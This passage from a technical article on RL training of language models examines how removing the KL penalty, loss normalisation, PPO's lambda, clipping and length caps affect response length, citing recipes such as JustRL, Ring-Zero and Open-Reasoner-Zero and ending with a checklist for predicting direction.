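| Ring-Zero first stage, from Tang and colleagues | July 2026 | 0.0001 | Loss | Every 400 steps |
| Ring-Zero later stages, from Tang and colleagues | July 2026 | 0 | None | None |

None of these recipes sums the KL penalty in the reward. Those that keep the penalty put it in the loss, using the k3 estimator, so a choice to continue can't be penalized for later departures from the reference model.

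Agent training has moved further away from the fixed reference. Lambert reports that GLM-5, a 2026 model from Z.ai, dropped the penalty to speed up improvement, and that Kimi's recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Lambert also helped develop TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal, and reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The final recipe therefore set β to zero. Instability increased in attempts with more than ten agent turns and did not appear in those with fewer than five.

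Lambert attributes much of this instability to a mismatch between the policy being updated and the model that generated its training text. The rounding errors that Tang and colleagues describe are one source of this mismatch. Long agent attempts are another, because the policy may be updated several times before an attempt is ready for training. Newer methods measure the mismatch and exclude tokens where it is too large.

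Methods that keep the policy close to the model that generates the text don't replace the KL penalty's effect on length. That model receives regular updates from the policy, so if the policy gradually writes longer responses, the model does too. A recipe described as strongly regularized can therefore have nothing that keeps response length near the starting model's.

The public evidence comes mostly from open recipes. DAPO said in March 2025 that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 reasoning model and DeepSeek's first report on R1 omitted key training details. DeepSeek later published more, including the KL coefficient and reset interval. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek added technical details in response to peer review at *Nature*, and quotes an outside researcher who said other firms should do the same. Without such disclosures,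 outsiders can't tell whether a company's models developed long responses with a KL penalty, with regular resets or with no reference model.

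## Predict what removal does to response length

Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective holds response length near the reference model's. Length then depends mainly on the reward, and to a lesser extent on how the code turns rewards into updates. Removing the penalty can therefore make responses longer or shorter, although they were longer in the two most direct comparisons.

### Two recipes with and without the penalty

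Hu and colleagues trained the Open-Reasoner-Zero models without a KL term. They tested that choice on their 7-billion-parameter model by comparing a penalty in the loss, a penalty in the reward and no penalty. With no penalty, responses to the training problems grew the most, and average accuracy on three math and science tests was highest. They plot the results as curves and give no lengths or coefficients in the text, so the comparison shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

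Putting the KL penalty in the loss also limited response length. Doing so can't penalize an earlier choice to continue for later departures from the reference model, so the effect can't come from a penalty on extra steps. The KL term could still have pulled the policy toward stopping when the reference model would, or it could have just slowed training, which Hu and colleagues say both forms of the penalty did.

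Their appendix describes a similar test on a Llama 3.1 model already fine-tuned on reasoning examples. The run without a KL loss had the steadiest reward and response length, but they do not say its responses were longer. They also report that a discount factor below 1 shortened responses, as expected, and made it hard to improve final accuracy.

A translation experiment shows the timing more clearly. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 base models to translate between English and Chinese. The reward combined a format check with an automatic score for translation quality, and the model could reason before translating. They compared β = 0.01 with β = 0 on the 7-billion-parameter model, repeating the experiment three times.

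Without the penalty, responses first became shorter, then fluctuated and gradually lengthened. The penalty restricted this later growth. Translation quality had already improved significantly by step 400 of about 1,640, before the large increase in length.

The extra reasoning doesn't seem to have increased the reward much. Feng and colleagues also trained a version that didn't have to reason before translating. It scored 69.62 on the quality metric for English-to-Chinese translation, compared with 69.43 for the version with reasoning and 67.25 for ordinary supervised training.

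This may explain how a weak penalty could limit length. Under the constant-stopping approximation, doubling the mean length adds about 0.31 nats, which is only 0.003 units of penalty at β = 0.01. A reward that clearly increases with length would easily outweigh that. But if the reward hardly depends on length, even a small penalty can keep responses near the reference model's length. Without the penalty, chance or the way the loss weights tokens can determine whether responses get longer or shorter.

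### Responses can also get shorter

JustRL, the recipe that He and colleagues used on small reasoning models, had no KL term and no explicit length penalty. Its responses averaged about 7,000 to 8,000 tokens at the start, fell to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000, and stayed there. This shows that responses can shrink by almost half without a KL penalty, but it doesn't show what removing the penalty did, because there was no matching run with one.

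The starting model's own responses suggest why. JustRL began from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* reports the lengths of that model's correct and incorrect answers:

| Test | Mean tokens, correct | Mean tokens, incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3,518 | 11,519 |
| AIME 2024 | 7,462 | 14,269 |

Hard problems lead to both longer responses and more mistakes, which explains part of the gap. JustRL also capped responses at about 15,000 tokens, and a response that reaches the cap before giving an answer gets no credit. The cap would favour shorter responses, and so would any tendency for long attempts at the same problem to fail.

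In the direct comparisons where removing the KL penalty shortened responses, the reward favoured brevity, as in the experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues and the self-certainty runs by Jin and colleagues.

Changing the training problems can also change whether responses grow or shrink. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on two datasets. Responses became much shorter when the model trained only on ViRL39k, a set of visual reasoning problems, and longer when the training also included the harder mathematics problems from DAPO. The paper attributes the difference to the more complex reasoning that the mathematics problems require.

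Changing the reward can affect response length just as much. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO. The paper's own method adds a reward for reasoning quality and a length penalty. Without the length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) reports that responses shortened quickly when only the final answer earned a reward, but stayed near the base model's length when a format reward was added. Accuracy ended up similar in both cases.

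### Three explanations for longer responses

If responses get longer after a team removes the penalty, there are three possible reasons. The penalty may have lowered the total reward with each extra step, it may have pulled the policy toward a reference model that wrote short answers, or it may have slowed training, so that the same growth would have come later even with the penalty.

A model that starts with long responses can separate these explanations. Suppose a team repeats JustRL with a KL penalty summed in the reward, using the starting model as a fixed reference. The coefficient should be large enough to reduce the divergence noticeably, but small enough that accuracy still improves. The three explanations predict different lengths:

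| Main effect of the penalty | Length early in training | Final length |
|---|---|---|
| Charges for extra steps | Falls faster than in JustRL | Below 4,000 tokens |
| Pulls toward the reference model | Falls more slowly | Above 5,000 tokens |
| Slows training | Falls more slowly | 4,000 to 5,000 tokens, reached later |

The second and third explanations are hard to tell apart in a short run, so both runs must continue until length levels off. Plotting length against training accuracy instead of step number also helps. If the curves for the two runs match, the penalty probably only slowed progress. If the penalised run has longer responses at the same accuracy, the pull toward the reference is the better explanation.

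The same plot would help with the Open-Reasoner-Zero comparison, which used a base model whose responses had room to get longer. All three explanations predict that responses in that comparison will be shorter with the penalty at a given step, so a plot against step number can't distinguish them.

One result suggests that the KL penalty discourages extra steps even when it is in the loss. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* trained a model with GRPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response earned the same reward, so only the KL term remained in the loss. The model soon produced outputs of fewer than 80 tokens, and the paper suggests that shorter responses probably had a lower KL penalty.

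That explanation is doubtful because the KL term's gradient is zero when the policy is identical to its reference, as it is at the start of such a run. Something else must have moved the policy first. One candidate is rounding error, which common optimisers can amplify when all the gradients are tiny. The caption of the paper's plot also describes a collapse in the minimum response length, so the average may have stayed much higher. Repeating the run without the KL term would show whether the term caused the collapse.

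### When a correctness reward favours length

The pull of a right-or-wrong reward depends on whether correct responses are longer than incorrect ones. The constant-stopping example shows how this works in GRPO. Let h be the policy's stopping probability at every token, T the number of tokens in a response and A its advantage. The update raises the network's score for the stop token in proportion to A(1 − h) where the response stopped, and lowers it in proportion to Ah at each of the T − 1 tokens where it continued. The total for one response is

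A · (1 − hT).

If every token has the same weight, the sum over the group is −h · Σ AT, because the advantages add up to zero. Stopping therefore becomes less likely when correct responses are longer on average than incorrect ones, and more likely when correct responses are shorter.

*Cliff* (2026), which proposes a way to reward individual reasoning steps, derives the same condition. It describes GRPO as amplifying any existing relationship between length and correctness in the policy's samples. If longer responses are more often correct only because they use a better method, training can also favour the unnecessary text that comes with it.

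Training in Open-Reasoner-Zero seems to have favoured longer responses. Hu and colleagues found that correct responses containing words such as "wait" or "recheck" were longer than the average response throughout training. Around step 680, the reward, the length of these responses and the average length of all responses began to rise faster.

### How the loss weights long responses

GRPO in its original form divides each response's loss by its length, which can reverse the direction. In the same example, the sum over the group becomes Σ A/T instead of −h · Σ AT. Suppose a group has two correct and two incorrect responses, with advantages of +1 and −1:

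| Correct responses (tokens) | Incorrect responses (tokens) | Equal weight for every token | Divided by response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 and 1,500 | 500 and 3,500 | Shorter | Longer |
| 500 and 3,500 | 1,500 and 1,500 | Longer | Shorter |

In the first row, the incorrect responses are longer on average, so equal token weights make the policy stop sooner. Dividing by response length makes each token of the 500-token failure count seven times as much as a token of the 3,500-token failure. The update then mainly discourages stopping early, and responses grow.

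Liu and colleagues identified this bias in 2025. Among correct responses, the division favours short ones, and among incorrect responses it favours long ones because it penalises each of their tokens less. When they removed the division, in a variant called Dr. GRPO, incorrect responses stopped growing progressively longer. They found the same division in several popular open-source versions of PPO, so switching to PPO doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

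*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* argues that dividing by length doesn't have such a simple effect, because a longer response also adds more terms to the loss. This is true of the response's total loss, but a single choice, such as whether to begin another check, still gets less weight in a longer response. The paper's own analysis agrees with Liu and colleagues that, among correct responses, a shorter one usually gets stronger reinforcement at its first token.

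The paper also argues that a negative advantage is enough to encourage longer responses, because it makes the final stop token less likely. Its proof holds the earlier tokens fixed. In GRPO, a negative advantage also makes those earlier tokens less likely, and each of them continued the response instead of ending it. The net effect depends on the lengths of the other responses in the group.

Removing the division by length can also lengthen responses. Tang and colleagues found that, on their 104-billion-parameter Ring-Zero model, summing the loss over tokens without dividing made the reasoning much longer, while dividing by length kept its length steady.

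The two findings are compatible because the division weakens the training signal from long responses, whether they are right or wrong. Restoring their full weight encourages long responses if they are mostly correct and discourages them if they are mostly failures.

CISPO, which gives unlikely tokens more influence over the update, improved the reward fastest in Ring-Zero's comparison of algorithms, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. CISPO and DAPO also lengthened responses faster than GRPO. A KL penalty that slows learning could therefore delay growth in length without directly penalizing length.

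Tang and colleagues found that responses kept getting longer even on simple questions that the model answered correctly on its first attempt. They call this length inertia. The first-stage recipe already included a small KL penalty, so a weak penalty doesn't always prevent it.

### PPO's lambda setting

Another PPO setting, lambda (λ), can affect length. It controls how much of the final reward reaches earlier tokens without going through the value function's predictions. If those predictions stay roughly constant over the response, the final reward reaches a token n steps earlier with weight λⁿ. At λ = 0.95, the weight is 0.36 for a token 20 steps before the end and 0.006 for one 100 steps before.

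When λ is below 1, the final reward mostly affects the decision to stop, because the stop token gets the full weight. A better-than-expected result makes stopping more likely, and a worse one makes it less likely. At λ = 1, the earlier choices to continue get the same weight as the stop token. In the constant-stopping example, the effects of continuing and stopping then cancel on average if the reward is unrelated to length.

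*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* reaches a similar conclusion by calculating the average loss for a response of a given length. With λ below 1, the loss favours longer responses when the model fails and shorter ones when it succeeds. The paper's evidence comes from four olympiad problems that the model never solved, so every response earned a reward of −0.5. As PPO training continued, responses grew longer and the loss fell.

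The effect may not last. PPO compares the reward with the value function's prediction, and if the value function learns to predict −0.5, another failure is no worse than predicted. The paper argues that the predictions don't fully adjust, so some of the effect remains.

Training on problems that the model sometimes solved had the opposite effect. After PPO training with λ = 0.95 on just eight such problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's response length on MATH-500 fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. On AIME 2024, length fell from 12,104 tokens to 6,752 and accuracy from 32.5% to 30.0%.

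The two teams that tested λ recommend different values. Hu and colleagues found that training was more stable at λ = 1, and that response length became unstable at 0.95. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* found that λ = 1 made learning slower and noisier, because errors in the value function add up over a long response. Hu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 128 problems at every step, which may have averaged out much of that noise. Comparisons of PPO runs with and without a KL penalty should therefore use the same λ for both.

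### What still limits length

Without the KL penalty, the main remaining limits are clipping, the tendency of on-policy training to stay near its starting point (as *RL's Razor* found), and any explicit caps or length penalties.

Clipping limits individual updates but allows large changes over time. JustRL's clipping range removes the incentive to push a token's probability below 0.8 times its value when the response was sampled. The stopping probability could still fall by a fifth with each batch and halve within four, which would double the mean length in the constant-stopping example. Open-Reasoner-Zero updated the policy only once per batch, so at each update the policy was still identical to the model that wrote the responses, and clipping had no effect.

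*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) describes a GRPO recipe with tight clipping and a strong KL penalty, in which the model kept writing self-contained solutions instead of making full use of its tools. The paper attributes this to the combination of the two constraints, so the result doesn't show how many more tool calls an agent would make if a team removed only the KL penalty.

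A length cap affects more than the longest responses. In Ring-Zero, raising the cap from 16,000 tokens to 32,000 nearly doubled the average response length but barely improved the reward. Tang and colleagues also found that when the format rule didn't require a proper ending, the model added garbled text after its answer and didn't stop. Giving credit only to responses that ended with the stop token prevented this.

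Explicit length penalties control response length more directly. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tested penalties of several strengths on 1.5-billion-parameter models. As the penalty weakened, responses grew gradually, while accuracy first improved and then levelled off.

Even a length penalty that applies only near the cap can reduce accuracy. When He and colleagues added DAPO's penalty for the last 4,000 tokens before the cap to JustRL, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. The model's choices also became much less varied, which they think kept it from exploring enough before it settled on shorter responses.

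### Checklist for predicting the direction

These checks use a sample of responses and the existing training code:

1. **Reference length.** Sample about 16 responses to each of a few hundred training problems from the current reference model, at temperature 1. If the recipe resets the reference, use the latest one. Compare its mean length with the policy's to see which way the penalty is pulling now.
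2. **The reward's pull.** For each problem, compare the lengths of the policy's correct and incorrect responses, counting responses that hit the cap as incorrect if the training reward does. Comparing within each problem avoids mistaking difficulty for an effect of length. Include any format reward or explicit length cost.
3. **Loss weighting.** Check whether the code divides each response's loss by its length and, for PPO, whether λ is below 1. Either setting can change the direction that the reward alone would suggest.
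4. **Placement of the penalty.** If the penalty is in the reward, plot the running total of KL against token position. A steady rise means that the penalty also charges for ordinary added text.

The table shows how removing the KL penalty is likely to change response length, compared with keeping it. These predictions assume that training stays stable and that the length cap is high enough for responses to grow.

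| Length that the reward and loss favour | Penalty was in the loss | Penalty was summed in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than the reference's | Longer | Longer, especially if KL rises steadily along the response |
| Shorter than the reference's | Shorter | Shorter if KL is concentrated in a few places; possibly longer if it rises steadily |
| No clear preference | Either direction, and it may vary between seeds | Longer if KL rises steadily; otherwise either direction |
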